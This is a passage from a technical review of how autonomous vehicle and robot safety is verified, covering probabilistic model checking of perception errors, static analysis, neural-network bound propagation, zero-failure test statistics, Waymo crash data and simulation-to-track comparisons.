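| True heading | Reported straight | Reported left | Reported right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight | 67.5% | 30.4% | 2.1% |
| Left | 4.3% | 95.7% | 0% |
| Right | 37.7% | 10.7% | 51.6% |

They replaced the camera and network with this table and a similar one for position, and connected the tables to simple models of the controller and the plane. The size of the resulting Markov chain doesn't depend on the size of the network. PRISM then calculated the probability that the plane leaves the taxiway or turns more than 35 degrees.

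One such failure can be traced by hand from the published probabilities. A plane starts on the centre line, heading straight. In about 27% of cases, the network's errors make the controller turn right, mostly because the network reports that the plane is heading left. The plane is then right of the line and heading right. From there, further errors make the controller turn right again in about 4% of cases, which the model counts as exceeding 35 degrees. The plane therefore has roughly a 1% chance of violating the requirement within two decisions. The network's accuracy alone would not reveal this, because the danger depends on the sequence of errors and how the controller responds to them. The 1% comes from a crude model with only three headings, so it is better for comparing designs than for predicting accidents.

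The mirror-image failure, two left turns in a row, has a chance below 1 in 100,000, partly because the network never reported "right" for the 2,101 images of a plane heading left. But zero errors in 2,101 images is compatible with a true rate of about 1 in 700, and even a Bayesian estimate of 1 in 2,104 makes this failure several times more likely. The total chance of failure hardly changes, because right turns account for most of it. Păsăreanu and colleagues also found almost no difference when they allowed for such unobserved errors in the one case they could calculate.

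Carrying the uncertainty through the calculation took so much computing time that little could be calculated. PRISM needed less than 0.1 seconds for 30 steps of the plane's movement when each probability was a single number, but a tool called FACT could not get beyond four steps in two hours when each probability was a confidence interval.

### Errors that persist from frame to frame

The TaxiNet model draws the perception error at each step independently of earlier ones, which is a common assumption. *How Does Perception Affect Safety* (2023), for example, calculates the probability of a collision as (1 − *P*)^*m*, where *P* is the chance of detecting the obstacle in one frame and *m* is the number of frames before a collision becomes unavoidable. With a 90% detection rate and ten frames, the chance of missing the obstacle every time is 1 in 10 billion. But low sun that hides the obstacle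 in one frame will probably hide it in the next nine too.

The assumption also affects a safeguard that Păsăreanu and colleagues added to the taxiing system. The safeguard rejects about 18% of images, those on which the network is likely to be wrong, and takes another picture each time. The system gives up after ten rejections in a row. The safeguard made the modelled plane safer. If rejections are independent, the chance of ten in a row is about 3 in 100 million, but with a dirty lens it could be close to certain.

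A Markov chain can model persistent errors, but its state has to include them. Suppose the toy car's sensor still misses 10% of the time on average, but misses again with probability 0.7 after a miss. When the modeller adds "missed last time" to the state, the calculated chance of a crash rises from 1% to 7%.

Piazzoni, Slavik and colleagues (2020), in *Modeling Perception Errors towards Robust Decision Making in Autonomous Vehicles*, set up a simulator experiment on perception errors with Apollo, an open-source driving system. They replaced its perception software with a two-state chain that switches between seeing and missing the vehicle ahead, and varied the share of time spent in each state and the average length of a spell, up to ten seconds. They varied the length of the gaps in detection because losing track of a vehicle for a long time may matter more than the average error, and the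 usual accuracy measures for perception don't capture this.

A test set of unrelated images can't supply the 0.7, because it contains no sequences. *The missing link* (2021), which sets out a safety case for perception, points out that engineers assess perception one frame at a time, but hazards come from sequences of frames. For instance, software that repeatedly misplaces an oncoming car may misjudge the car's speed and turn left in front of it. The proposed safety case connects single-frame performance to such hazards with a formula that can differ between conditions such as rain and clear weather.

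In *Conservative Perception Models for Probabilistic Verification*, Cleaveland, Lu and colleagues (2025) checked a probabilistic model against simulated crashes. Their car had automatic emergency braking and the image-recognition network YOLO11. They divided the distance to the obstacle into 40 bins and calculated a confidence interval for the detection rate in each. If each interval had 95% confidence, about two would be wrong on average, so they used 99.875% per bin, which gives 95% confidence that all 40 are right. They then widened every interval, because detection also varies within a bin. The result was an interval Markov decision process, which they analysed in PRISM.

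To test the prediction, they ran the braking system 500 times from 50 metres away at 20 metres per second, and it crashed 330 times. Their model's range contained the measured safety probability for every bin size they tried, while a model with single estimated detection rates never did.

The confidence intervals still assume that the frames are independent. The 181,000 frames came from only 500 approaches to the obstacle, or about nine frames per approach in each five-metre bin. If those nine frames nearly always agree, the data contain far fewer independent observations than the calculation assumes, and the intervals should be up to three times wider. The extra widening may have compensated for this here, but the team's guarantee does not cover dependence between frames.

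## What static analysis establishes

A controller can follow a proved braking rule and still fail because its program divides by zero. Models of a car usually leave out such details, but static analysis works on the program text, which contains them. It can calculate with every possible speed at once instead of trying them one at a time.

### Ranges instead of values

Suppose the braking car estimates how many seconds remain before it reaches the vehicle ahead, and brakes if there are fewer than two:

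```
int closing = v_own - v_lead;   // both speeds: 0 to 50 m/s
int ttc = gap / closing;        // gap: 0 to 200 m
if (ttc < 2) brake();
```

These inputs have 522,801 possible combinations, but an analyser can cover them all in one pass by tracking a range for each variable. The value of `closing` can range from 0 − 50 = −50 to 50 − 0 = 50. This range includes 0, so the analyser reports a possible division by zero on the second line. The alarm is correct, because `closing` is 0 when both vehicles travel at 30 metres per second, and on many processors the division then stops the program.

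A developer might fix this by dividing only if `closing != 0`. Division by zero is then impossible, but the analyser still raises a false alarm because it stores only the two ends of the range, and removing 0 from the middle changes neither. The analyser can avoid this by also recording whether each variable can be zero.

This technique is called abstract interpretation. *Formal Runtime Error Detection During Development in the Automotive Industry* (Hecking-Harbusch, Quante and Schlund, 2023) describes how the engineering company Bosch uses it. The analyser replaces actual values with abstract ones, such as ranges, which cover everything the program can do and usually more. In a loop, it repeats the calculation until the ranges stop changing. The final ranges are an invariant, cruder than the one in the braking proof but found automatically. Analysers combine many abstractions to reduce false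 alarms. Astrée, the commercial tool that Bosch uses, has over 40, according to *A Review of Formal Methods applied to Machine Learning* (2021).

With both abstractions, the analyser reports nothing about the repaired program, which still has a dangerous fault. If the vehicle ahead is pulling away at 10 metres per second, `closing` is −10. The estimated time is then zero or negative, which is less than two, so the car brakes for no reason. The analyser misses this fault because it looks for run-time errors, and the fault breaks no rule of the programming language. Dividing only if `closing > 0` would have fixed both this fault and the original one. But a program can also implement a wrong requirement without any run-time error.

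### Sound analysers and bug finders

A sound analyser reports every possible fault of a certain class, as long as its assumptions hold, so an empty report proves that there are no such faults. It also raises false alarms. A bug finder looks for suspicious patterns and may miss faults, so an empty report from one is only weak evidence that there are none. It is usually easier to apply, though, and can look for faults that no sound tool covers. Brat's *Reducing V&V cost of flight critical systems* uses "sound" in nearly the opposite sense, for an analyser that never reports an error that isn't there.

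Brat describes IKOS, a NASA analyser based on abstract interpretation, and its results on seven programs, mostly drone autopilots. The team checked for buffer overruns, in which a program reads or writes outside an array. IKOS produced no warnings for four of the programs. For the others, it gave warnings on 6% to 11% of the checks. One of these contains an experimental neural network controller for an F-15 and stores the size of a matrix in the same block of memory as the matrix, so the analyser has to track the memory's contents as well as its limits.

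The number of false alarms also depends on how much the analyser can find out about the rest of the system. Hecking-Harbusch and colleagues analysed a braking subsystem of about 6,000 lines in three ways:

| Method | Alarms | Code reached |
|---|---|---|
| Whole subsystem at once | 21 | 65% |
| Each module alone | 92 | 94% |
| Each module alone, with contracts | 12 | 99% |

An analyser that examines a module alone has to assume that functions in other modules may return any value. The team's software infers contracts to rule out some of these values. For example, if one module divides by the result of a function in another, and analysis of that function shows that it always returns at least 1, the software records this as a guarantee and no longer raises a false alarm about division by zero. Inferred contracts helped less in a cruise control subsystem, where they reduced the alarms only from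 304 to 301. Experts then wrote 13 contracts by hand, which reduced the number to 173.

### Data races and late messages

Robot programs usually run several tasks at once. Two tasks race if they can access the same memory at the same time and at least one of them writes to it. Suppose a count of unread radar messages is 5, and one task adds 1 while another subtracts 1. The first task reads 5, but before it can write its result, the second task interrupts it, also reads 5 and writes 4. The first task then writes 6 instead of the correct 5, and a test may never produce the exact timing that causes this error.

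Tulsyan, Pai and D'Souza (2020), in *Static Race Detection for RTOS Applications*, check whether one access in each such pair could happen in the middle of the other. Six rules can exclude this, for example when the other task is suspended at that point. Their tool reports every pair that the rules don't exclude. They tried it on small benchmarks and a fragment of ArduPilot, an open-source drone autopilot, which they had translated for a different operating system. Overall, 73% of the reported races were real.

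Late data can be as dangerous as wrong data, for example when the perception software's report reached the braking controller 0.2 seconds late. Many robots use the Robot Operating System (ROS), in which separate programs exchange messages and a scheduler decides which message to handle next. A static timing analysis calculates the longest possible delay from sensor to brakes, given the scheduler's rules and the longest time each handler can run. *Timing Analysis and Priority-driven Enhancements of ROS 2 Multi-threaded Executors* (2024) extends this analysis to schedulers that run several handlers in parallel, which earlier analyses did not cover. *A Survey of Real-Time Support, Analysis, and Advancements in ROS 2* (2026) describes using model checking to verify delays instead. Both methods need the handlers' running times as input. If these come from measurements, a handler may still take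 longer on the road than it did in any measured run.

Such faults occur in practice. *An Empirical Study of Interaction Bugs in ROS-based Software* (2025) identified 12 bugs caused by poor synchronisation and 11 caused by misuse of the scheduler. Checking the age of data can protect a program, but such checks seem to be rare. *LLM-Assisted Dynamic Threat Analysis for Attacker-Reachable Software Weaknesses in Autonomous Vehicles* (Haque, Dasgupta and colleagues, 2026) found 2,274 checks on data in the driving system Autoware, of which only 22 concerned timeouts or stale data. The study classified the checks with rough rules, so the exact number is uncertain.

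### Mixed-up units

A compiler does not distinguish 5 metres from 5 centimetres if the code stores both as 5. *SA4U* (Taylor, Wang and colleagues, 2022) describes a resulting error in ArduPilot. One function predicted the vertical distance between a drone and an obstacle, but stored positions in centimetres and speeds in metres per second. If the obstacle is 20 metres away and the drone approaches at 10 metres per second, the distance after one second should be 10 metres. The function would calculate 2,000 − 10 = 1,990 centimetres, or 19.9 metres, so the drone could fail to detect that it was about to pass too close.

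A unit checker attaches a unit to each variable and reports operations that mix units. The units are hard to find out because programmers rarely write them down in a form that a tool can read. Ore, Detweiler and Elbaum (2017), in *Lightweight Detection of Physical Unit Inconsistencies without Program Annotations*, took the units from standard ROS messages, which define positions in metres, for example. They found inconsistencies in 11% of 213 open-source systems, and 87% of their high-confidence reports were correct.

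Taylor and colleagues get units from the definitions of messages between drones and their operators, and from simulated flights. If a variable's value always stays close to the simulated altitude in metres, their tool labels the variable as metres. It found 14 new bugs in ArduPilot and PX4, another open-source autopilot, and five of six known bugs. But the tool can assign the wrong unit, so it can miss bugs as well as raise false alarms.

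Most of the 14 bugs involved coordinate frames. A position "2 metres ahead" is a different point when measured from a camera than from the centre of the robot. *PhysFrame* (Kate, Chinn and colleagues, 2021) describes a tool that looks for errors of this kind. The team ran it on 180 ROS projects and judged 154 of its 190 reports to be correct.

A correctly reported unit mismatch is not always a bug. Some robots steer by driving their left and right wheels at different speeds, and their programs often calculate a wheel's speed by subtracting the turning rate from the forward speed. This mixes radians per second with metres per second, but developers do it deliberately. *Is it a Bug?*, by Canelas, Tabor and colleagues, examined 180 mismatches reported by an earlier tool and found that only a minority were ordinary programming errors. The 87% above therefore does not measure the share of reports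 that would make a robot misbehave.

### How many alarms matter

Tools differ greatly in how many of their alarms are worth acting on. The table includes the studies described above and two studies of bug finders, *Security and Performance Considerations in ROS 2* (2018) and *An Empirical Security Analysis of Open-Source Software Used in Onboard Satellite Systems* (2026).

| Source | Code | Alarms reviewed | Judged real |
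|---|---|---|---|
| Hecking-Harbusch and colleagues | Automotive software library | 10 to 100 per module | about 10% |
| *Security and Performance Considerations in ROS 2* | ROS 2 | 19 | 37% |
| Taylor and colleagues | Five files from ArduPilot and PX4 | 32 | 63% |
| *An Empirical Security Analysis of Open-Source Software Used in Onboard Satellite Systems* | Satellite software | 360 | 78% |
| Kate and colleagues | 180 ROS projects | 190 | 81% |

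The table does not rank the tools. The lowest figure belongs to the only sound analyser in the table, which has to report anything it can't rule out, and Hecking-Harbusch and colleagues consider 10% remarkably high for industrial use. "Real" also means something different in each row. At Bosch it meant that developers should change the code, while the satellite figure excludes only false positives. Researchers often decide for themselves which reports are real. Kate and colleagues sent 52 of their reports to developers, who replied to 18 and confirmed or fixed the problem in 15.

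Raw alert totals are even less informative. *Software Quality Assessment for Robot Operating System* (2020) counted 33,533 alerts in ROS 2 code, but 62% were about coding style. In *Unveiling Security Weaknesses in Autonomous Driving Systems* (2025), Cheng, Li and colleagues ran the bug finder CodeQL on Autoware, Apollo and the simulator AirSim. Possible integer overflows made up 59.6% of the results, and problems often stayed in the code for more than six months. Developers may have overlooked them or judged them harmless.

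The obvious way to check suspicious code is to run it. Haque and colleagues selected 740 places in Autoware and had language models write small programs to test each one with unusual inputs. They confirmed no faults, but this is almost no evidence that these places are free of faults, because only 652 of the 2,960 generated programs ran, and many of those had replaced Autoware's functions with dummies. All 37 crashes happened in the dummies. The team used two small open models with roughly 20 billion parameters each, so the result is also poor evidence about what the best models of 2026 could do.

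### Neural networks

A neural network is a long calculation, so an analyser can track ranges through it in the same way. This is called bound propagation. Take a tiny network that looks at two pixels with brightness *p* and *q*, and reports a vehicle if its score is positive:

```
h1 = max(0, 2p − q)
h2 = max(0, p − 2q)
score = h1 − h2
```

For an image with *p* = 0.8 and *q* = 0.3, the score is 1.1. To find out whether small changes to the image could alter the answer, the analyser gives each pixel a range and calculates the range of every later value:

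| Change per pixel | *h1* | *h2* | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| up to 0.1 | 1.0 to 1.6 | 0 to 0.5 | 0.5 to 1.6 |
| up to 0.2 | 0.7 to 1.9 | 0 to 0.8 | −0.1 to 1.9 |

The first row is a proof that no change of up to 0.1 makes the network miss the vehicle. The second row proves nothing, because its range includes negative scores. The lowest possible score is actually 0.7, so this is another false alarm. It arises because the lowest *h1* needs a dark first pixel and the highest *h2* needs a bright one, but the analyser combines the two as if both could happen at once. More precise methods track how each value depends on the pixels, but take more computing time.

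Each kind of operation in a network needs a rule for calculating its range, and the rule is sound only if the range contains every value the operation can produce. *Cost-Driven Synthesis of Sound Abstract Interpreters* (2025) describes a system that generates such rules and uses a separate program to verify that each one is sound.

A result like the first row is called local robustness. It applies to one image and one size of change. It doesn't establish that the answer was right, since a network that reports a vehicle in every image is also robust. It also doesn't cover a different vehicle, or rain that changes the pixels by more than 0.1. Even proving it for 10,000 images doesn't establish how well those images represent the road.

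The proof may also fail on a real computer, because it usually treats the network's values as exact real numbers. Many networks use 32-bit floating-point numbers, which have only about seven significant digits. In this format, 100,000,000 + 1 rounds to 100,000,000, so (100,000,000 + 1) − 100,000,000 gives 0 instead of 1. If a network calculates its score this way, the proof can show that the score is positive even though the car's computer gets zero. Rounding errors are normally far smaller than this, so they matter mainly when the proved margin is tiny or when someone has designed a network to exploit them. A verifier can allow for rounding by widening its ranges, but it has to cover the arithmetic of the car's computer as well as its own, because the two may add the same numbers in a different order and get different results.

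Ordinary programs have the same problem. Brat reports that a NASA analysis of rounding errors found faults in the algorithm aircraft use to encode the positions they broadcast. The work led to a formally verified version.

### What a clean report depends on

An engineer can dismiss an alarm without fixing anything. If a sound analyser raises 1,000 alarms and engineers fix 100 and dismiss 900, the claim that the program has no run-time errors depends on 900 human judgements. If one in 300 of those judgements is wrong, three faults remain even though the analyser reported all of them.

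Engineers can also give the analyser facts to assume. Telling Astrée that `closing` is always positive would silence the division-by-zero alarm, but the program would still stop when both vehicles travel at the same speed. Contracts are safer because the analyser can check that a function meets its guarantee, as well as assume that guarantee elsewhere. Hecking-Harbusch and colleagues recommend contracts over comments that dismiss alarms.

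Several other conditions are easy to overlook:

- **Missing libraries.** The analyser needs a substitute for any function whose code it doesn't have. If the substitute returns every possible value but the real function also overwrites a shared variable, the analysis can miss a fault.
- **Code after an error.** If a line is certain to fail, Astrée stops following that path. Faults further along may appear only after someone fixes the first one.
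- **Precision settings.** On a control program of about two million lines, Bosch's analysis took more than three days at low precision, and the team abandoned a high-precision run after several weeks. Analysing the modules separately took 12 hours.
- **Hardware settings.** The product 200 × 200 fits in a 32-bit integer but overflows a 16-bit one, so an analyser set up for the wrong processor can miss the overflow.

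The analyser itself may have bugs. *A Review of Formal Methods applied to Machine Learning* points out that researchers usually prove an analyser's soundness on paper, which leaves room for mistakes in both the proof and the analyser's code. Unless the analysis covers the compiled program, it can also miss faults that a compiler bug adds to the car's software.

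## What simulation and physical testing establish

Physical tests can reveal a compiler bug or a late message that every check of the model and the program text missed, because they run the whole machine, including the parts nobody thought to model. But each test covers only one case, so the strength of the evidence depends on how many cases engineers can run and how closely those cases resemble real use.

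### From the simulator to the road

Most test programmes start in a simulator, where the driving software receives artificial sensor data and a physics program moves a simulated car. Engineers can control every detail, run thousands of copies at once and repeat crashes without harming anyone. But the simulator only approximates friction, radar echoes and pedestrians, and the software often runs on an ordinary server instead of the car's own computer.

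In hardware-in-the-loop testing, engineers connect the car's real computer, and sometimes its real brakes, to the simulator. The tests then include the hardware's actual timing, so they can expose faults like the distance report that reached the braking controller 0.2 seconds late. But the hardware can't run faster than real time, and running more tests at once takes more rigs.

On a test track, the car, the tyres and the weather are real, but the other road users are usually foam cars and dummies, and a crew has to reset the scene after each run. On public roads everything is real, but engineers can't choose what happens, and they may drive for weeks without meeting the situation they want to test.

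### Trials without a failure

For the braking system that ran 30,000 cycles without a failure, the upper bound on the failure rate *p* came from setting (1 − *p*)^30,000 equal to 5%. The same reasoning works for any number *n* of independent trials and any confidence level *c*. The engineer sets (1 − *p*)^*n* equal to 1 − *c* and takes logarithms:

*n* = ln(1 − *c*)/ln(1 − *p*)

To show at a 95% confidence level that a car fails in fewer than one trial in 1,000, engineers need 2,995 trials without a failure. To show that the failure rate is below some other small value *p*, they need about 3/*p* trials without a failure.

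The formula puts a number on the trade between realism and coverage. Suppose each scenario lasts 30 seconds, the simulator runs at normal speed on 1,000 computers, and a track crew needs ten minutes per run over an eight-hour day:

| Test | Trials in a day | 95% upper bound after a day without failures |
|---|---|---|
| Simulator | 2,880,000 | 1 in 960,000 |
| One hardware-in-the-loop rig | 2,880 | 1 in 960 |
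| Test track | 48 | 1 in 16 |

The first bound is the tightest, but it applies to the simulated car.

For a small software module, a finite set of tests can amount to a proof. *Complete Agent-driven Model-based System Testing for Autonomous Systems* (Eder, Huang and Peleska, 2021) describes such tests for the controller of a driverless freight train. The controller's inputs include real numbers, such as the train's position, but it can only command the engine to brake, coast or accelerate. The tester groups inputs that should have the same effect, which reduces the controller's model to a finite state machine. A known algorithm then generates input sequences that expose any departure from this machine, and the tester runs them with one concrete value from each group. Under certain assumptions, such as a limit on the number of states in the program, every faulty program fails at least one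 test. Engineers with access to the source code can check these assumptions by static analysis.

This proof covers only the module's logic, not the whole train. Eder and colleagues therefore add system tests, some on the real vehicle and the rest in simulators, because nobody could run all the necessary tests on the vehicle. They point out that developers must then justify trusting the simulator as a replica of the vehicle.

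### 275 million miles

In 2016, Kalra and Paddock applied the zero-failure formula to driverless cars in *Driving to Safety*, a report from the research organisation RAND. US traffic killed 1.09 people per 100 million miles in 2013 (*p* = 0.0000000109 per mile). To show with 95% confidence that their death rate is no higher, driverless cars would have to drive about 275 million miles without a death. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 mph would take 12.5 years to cover that distance. Reported injuries are far more common, at 77 per 100 million miles, so 3.9 million miles without an injury would be enough to show that their injury rate is no higher.

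Even 275 million miles without a death would show only that the cars are no worse than human drivers. Estimating their death rate to within 20% takes far more driving. The standard deviation of a count of *x* deaths is roughly √*x*, so the relative error at a 95% confidence level is 1.96/√*x*, which falls to 20% when *x* is 96. At the human death rate, 96 deaths would take 8.8 billion miles. Kalra and Paddock calculate that if the cars were 20% safer than human drivers, a test would need 11 billion miles to have an 80% chance of showing it.

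The zero-failure formula no longer applies once a failure occurs. Engineers can then use the Clopper-Pearson interval, which extends the same reasoning to any number of failures. After *k* failures in *n* trials, the upper bound is the failure rate *p* at which the chance of seeing *k* or fewer failures is only 1 − *c*:

```
 k
 Σ  [n! / (i! (n − i)!)] pⁱ (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ⁱ  =  1 − c
i=0
```

When *k* is zero, the left side becomes (1 − *p*)^*n*, which gives the zero-failure formula. A two-sided 95% interval splits the remaining 5% equally between its ends. The upper end is the failure rate at which *k* or fewer failures would have a 2.5% chance, and the lower end is the rate at which *k* or more failures would have a 2.5% chance. For example, after two failures in 1,000 trials, the observed rate is 0.2% and the 95% interval runs from 0.02% to 0.72%.

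Each death during a road test adds to the distance needed to show a rate below 1.09 per 100 million miles:

| Deaths during the test | Miles needed |
|---|---|
| 0 | 275 million |
| 1 | 435 million |
| 2 | 578 million |
| 5 | 964 million |

### Driverless miles in 2026

The death rate for human driving in 2025 was almost the same as in 2013. The U.S. Department of Transportation's *Trump’s Transportation Department Announces Record-Low Traffic Deaths & Fatality Rates in 2025* (2026) estimates it at 1.10 deaths per 100 million miles. NHTSA's *Traffic Safety Facts Crash Stats* (2026) estimates a rate of 0.99 for the first quarter of 2026, which would raise the failure-free mileage required to about 303 million.

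Driverless mileage has changed much more. Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in several US cities, reports 271.3 million miles without a human driver through June 2026. The total through March was a little over 220 million, according to Quartz (2026), so Waymo added roughly 50 million miles in three months. RAND's hypothetical fleet of 100 cars would have needed more than two years to drive those 50 million miles.

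Waymo's total is very close to RAND's 275 million miles, but people have died in crashes involving its cars. NBC Bay Area described a January 2025 collision in San Francisco as the first fatal crash involving a driverless car. Boing Boing's *Waymo autonomous vehicle involved in fatal accident in Tempe Arizona* (2025) reports another. According to Waymo, its car was yielding to a pedestrian when a motorcyclist hit it from behind, and a second car then hit the motorcyclist. CBS News' *Man dies after being hit by car, causing him to hit Waymo* (2026) reports a third death, in Dallas in August 2026, after the period covered by the mileage total.

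If the first two deaths were the only ones in 271.3 million miles, the observed rate is 0.74 per 100 million miles, below the human rate. But the 95% Clopper-Pearson interval runs from 0.09 to 2.7, so the data are consistent with the cars being anywhere from ten times safer than average traffic to more than twice as deadly. Waymo also says it does not yet have enough miles to test for a difference in deaths.

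The comparison with the national rate is crude because the national rate includes driving on freeways and in snowstorms, which Waymo's data leave out. The national rate also counts each death once, however many vehicles were in the crash, whereas Waymo's record includes every crash involving one of its cars, whoever caused it. A national rate calculated in Waymo's way would be higher.

A large improvement would be much easier to demonstrate than RAND's 20%. If the true fatality rate of driverless cars were one fifth of the human rate, there would be an 87% chance of two or fewer deaths in 578 million miles, which would be enough to show that they are safer. Waymo would drive that far in about a year and a half at its current pace.

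The evidence on injuries is already strong. Waymo reports 82% fewer crashes with any injury than human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same areas, or about 180 instead of 1,020. It reports 95% fewer crashes with a serious injury or a death, or about 3 instead of 58. If we treat the 58 as exact, the 95% interval for this reduction is about 85% to 99%.

This doesn't show that deaths have also fallen by 95%. Deaths count as "serious injury or worse", so the San Francisco and Tempe crashes are probably two of the three. The category omits any case where the company could not get a police report in time.

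*Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), an independent comparison by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, covers fewer miles, about 50 million driverless miles from 2021 to 2024. It reports 81% fewer injury crashes, close to the company's own figure. For all crashes that a person would normally report to the police, the reduction was 68%. It ranged from 76% in Phoenix to 35% in San Francisco, but in Austin, where the sample was small, Waymo's rate was 4% higher than the human rate.

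The researchers had to use considerable judgement to make the records comparable. Until 2025, companies had to report even a car scraping its underside as it entered a parking lot, while people leave about half of all crashes unreported. The researchers judged that only 22% of 736 driverless-industry crashes would normally have reached the police. They could calculate a crash rate only for Waymo, because other companies don't publish their mileage.

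Many of the remaining crashes involved serious errors by other drivers, according to Understanding AI's *Human drivers keep crashing into Waymos*, which reviewed 78 Waymo crashes that caused an injury or set off an airbag between August 2025 and March 2026. These crashes still belong in the comparison with human drivers, because a human might have avoided some of them and the human figures also include crashes in which the driver was not at fault.

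Some of the evidence about deaths has to come from simulation. Waymo reconstructed fatal crashes between human drivers in Chandler, Arizona, and replaced one driver in each with its own software. The software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had started it, and 82% of crashes when it replaced the other driver. These results are encouraging, but the first is partly built into the test. For example, replacing a drunk, speeding driver with software that doesn't speed removes the cause of the crash. Reconstructions of human crashes also can't reveal new kinds of crash that only a driverless car would cause.

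### Searching for failures

Most random simulation runs reveal little, because nearly all driving is uneventful. Engineers can instead use a program that searches for failures. It runs a scenario, measures how close the car came to hitting something, slightly changes the speed, fog or timing, and keeps the changes that reduce that distance. If the closest distance falls from 20 metres to 12 and then to 3, the next few changes may produce a crash.

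A crash found this way is a good reason to fix the software, but it doesn't show how often the system fails. If 40 of the last 100 runs in a search end in a crash, that is because the search program selected conditions likely to cause one. The same combination of speed, fog and timing might occur on the road once a week or once in a thousand years. A search that finds no crash doesn't give an upper bound on the failure rate either, because the zero-failure formula requires trials drawn at random from the operating domain.

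Importance sampling makes dangerous events more common in the simulator, then corrects the results for the events' real frequency. Suppose the vehicle ahead brakes violently in one of 100,000 encounters. An engineer simulates 1,000 encounters, makes the vehicle brake violently in half of them, and sees 50 crashes, all in that half. Violent braking is 50,000 times as common in the simulator as on the road, so each crash counts as 1/50,000 of a crash. The estimated crash rate is 50/1,000 × 1/50,000, or one in a million encounters. Ordinary simulation would need about 50 million runs to produce as many crashes.

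The estimate has two weaknesses. First, it depends on how often vehicles brake violently, and if the true figure is one in 10,000, the crash rate is ten times higher. Second, the 500 ordinary encounters produced no crashes, but by the zero-failure formula this shows only that fewer than 0.6% of ordinary encounters end in one, a bound about 6,000 times the estimate. The figure of one in a million is therefore good evidence about crashes after violent braking, but a bound on all crashes needs many more ordinary runs or a separate argument that ordinary encounters are safe.

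Subset simulation estimates the probability of a rare event in stages. Of 1,000 random runs, perhaps 10 bring the car within 10 metres of an obstacle. The engineer restarts the simulator from those 10 moments, with fresh random events, to make 1,000 new runs. Suppose 10 of these come within 2 metres, and 10 of the next 1,000 end in a crash. The estimated probability of a crash is then 1/100 × 1/100 × 1/100, again one in a million, after only 3,000 runs.

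Restarting simulations from near misses works when crashes develop gradually. If a child runs out from behind a parked van, there may be no earlier near miss to restart from. The later runs also start from only 10 moments, so they contain less information than 1,000 independent runs.

### Repeating simulated tests on a track

All of these estimates depend on the simulator being accurate, which can be checked by repeating simulated tests with a real car. In *Formal Scenario-Based Testing of Autonomous Vehicles*, Fremont, Kim and colleagues (2020) generated and simulated scenarios in which a pedestrian crosses in front of a driverless car, then staged a selection of them on a test track. Of the tests that were unsafe in simulation, 62.5% were also unsafe on the track, and 93.3% of those that were safe in simulation were also safe on the track.

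There were few track runs. The percentages fit 5 out of 8 and 14 out of 15, which give 95% Clopper-Pearson intervals of 24% to 91% and 68% to 99.8%. The results are still useful for choosing tests, because a failure in simulation was much more likely than a success to be followed by a failure on the track.

The track results are less encouraging for estimating failure rates from simulation. Suppose 1% of simulated runs are unsafe, and that exactly 62.5% of those runs and 6.7% of the safe ones would fail in reality. The unsafe runs would then contribute real failures equal to about 0.6% of all runs, and the safe runs about 6.6%. The real failure rate would be about 7%, and the simulator would have missed more than nine tenths of the failures. This calculation probably exaggerates the problem, because engineers tend to stage tests close to the boundary between safe and unsafe, where small errors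 matter most. But to support a failure rate of one in a million, a simulator must almost never miss a failure, and 15 track runs are too few to establish that.

Track and simulator results can differ because the track test didn't run exactly as planned. For example, a dummy might start crossing half a second late. Engineers can repeat each track test several times to measure this variation before they attribute a difference to simulator error.

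Newer research has not filled the gap. Chur and colleagues mapped the field and found far fewer papers on real-world tests than on simulation.

### Conditions, clusters and software updates

The zero-failure formula and the Clopper-Pearson interval require independent trials that represent real use and all test the same system. Road tests rarely meet any of these requirements completely.

Waymo's published data come from city streets that the company had mapped in advance, and they include no appreciable snow. Such gaps can matter even when the missing conditions are rare. If 2% of a car's driving will be in snow, and it fails in snow 100 times as often as elsewhere, its overall failure rate is about three times the rate in a snow-free test. Testing over more snow-free miles would narrow the confidence interval but would not correct this underestimate.

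Failures also tend to cluster, as when low sun hides an obstacle in one camera frame after another. Salako and Zhao (2022), in *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests*, give another reason: a first failure can corrupt the software's internal data and make the next one more likely. Simulated trials can be even more alike. If engineers make 10,000 runs by slightly varying 100 basic scenarios, and the variations never change the outcome, the runs count as only 100 trials. If there are no failures, the upper bound on the failure probability is then 3%, not 0.03%.

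Salako and Zhao also found that in some situations a record with no failures supports less confidence than one with a few, because a few isolated failures are evidence that failures don't cluster. A test with no failures may not have run long enough to reach a cluster.

Software updates are the hardest problem to avoid, because developers test a car partly to improve it. Zhao, Robu and colleagues (2019) point out in *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing* that a fatal failure could lead to a redesign that makes the earlier data obsolete. They also show that evidence gathered before the road test can lower or raise the mileage needed.

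Waymo combines the miles of all its software versions because dividing them would leave too few for a comparison. The combined total is a reasonable way to measure the service's overall effect on safety, but it is weaker evidence about the version now on the road. If a version has driven only 20 million miles without a death, the formula gives an upper bound of 15 deaths per 100 million miles, about 14 times the human rate. An engineer who also counts miles from older versions has to argue that the update did not make the car more dangerous.

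An update may also fail to fix the fault that prompted it. Waymo cars had driven past stopped school buses with flashing red lights, and the company said it had finished installing corrected software by November 17, 2025. According to The Machine Record, most of the reported incidents happened after that date, and NHTSA opened a recall query in November 2026 to examine whether the fix had worked. Waymo's recall filing reported no collisions, so these incidents would not have appeared in its crash rate.

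## Comparing methods on the same requirement

Engineers can check one requirement with a model checker, a simulator and a physical test, and compare the results. If the results differ, either one of them is wrong or the methods are checking different things, and engineers learn about the robot or their models by finding out which. Webster and colleagues call this corroborative verification and validation. Their study of a robot that hands table legs to a person is especially useful because it reports the earlier wrong results as well as the final ones.

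### The handover

The robot, BERT 2, has a humanoid upper body. At a signal from the person, it picks up a table leg, holds it out and announces that it is ready. The person confirms, looks at the leg and pulls gently on it. The robot then checks whether the person's head is turned towards the leg, whether a hand is on it, and whether the robot's own fingers have shifted under the pull. If all three checks succeed, it lets go. Otherwise it keeps the leg and eventually gives up.

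The main requirement was that at least 95% of handovers succeed in a factory, or 60% in a research laboratory. The team compared success rates because three methods can easily agree on a yes-or-no question even if their models differ greatly. They considered only a person who knows the robot and wants the handover to work.

### Three different answers

The team used model checking first. They had no measurements of the sensors' accuracy, so they guessed that each sensor is right 95% of the time. PRISM calculated a success rate of almost exactly 100%. The modelled robot keeps taking new readings for up to 100 seconds, so an occasional wrong reading only delays the handover.

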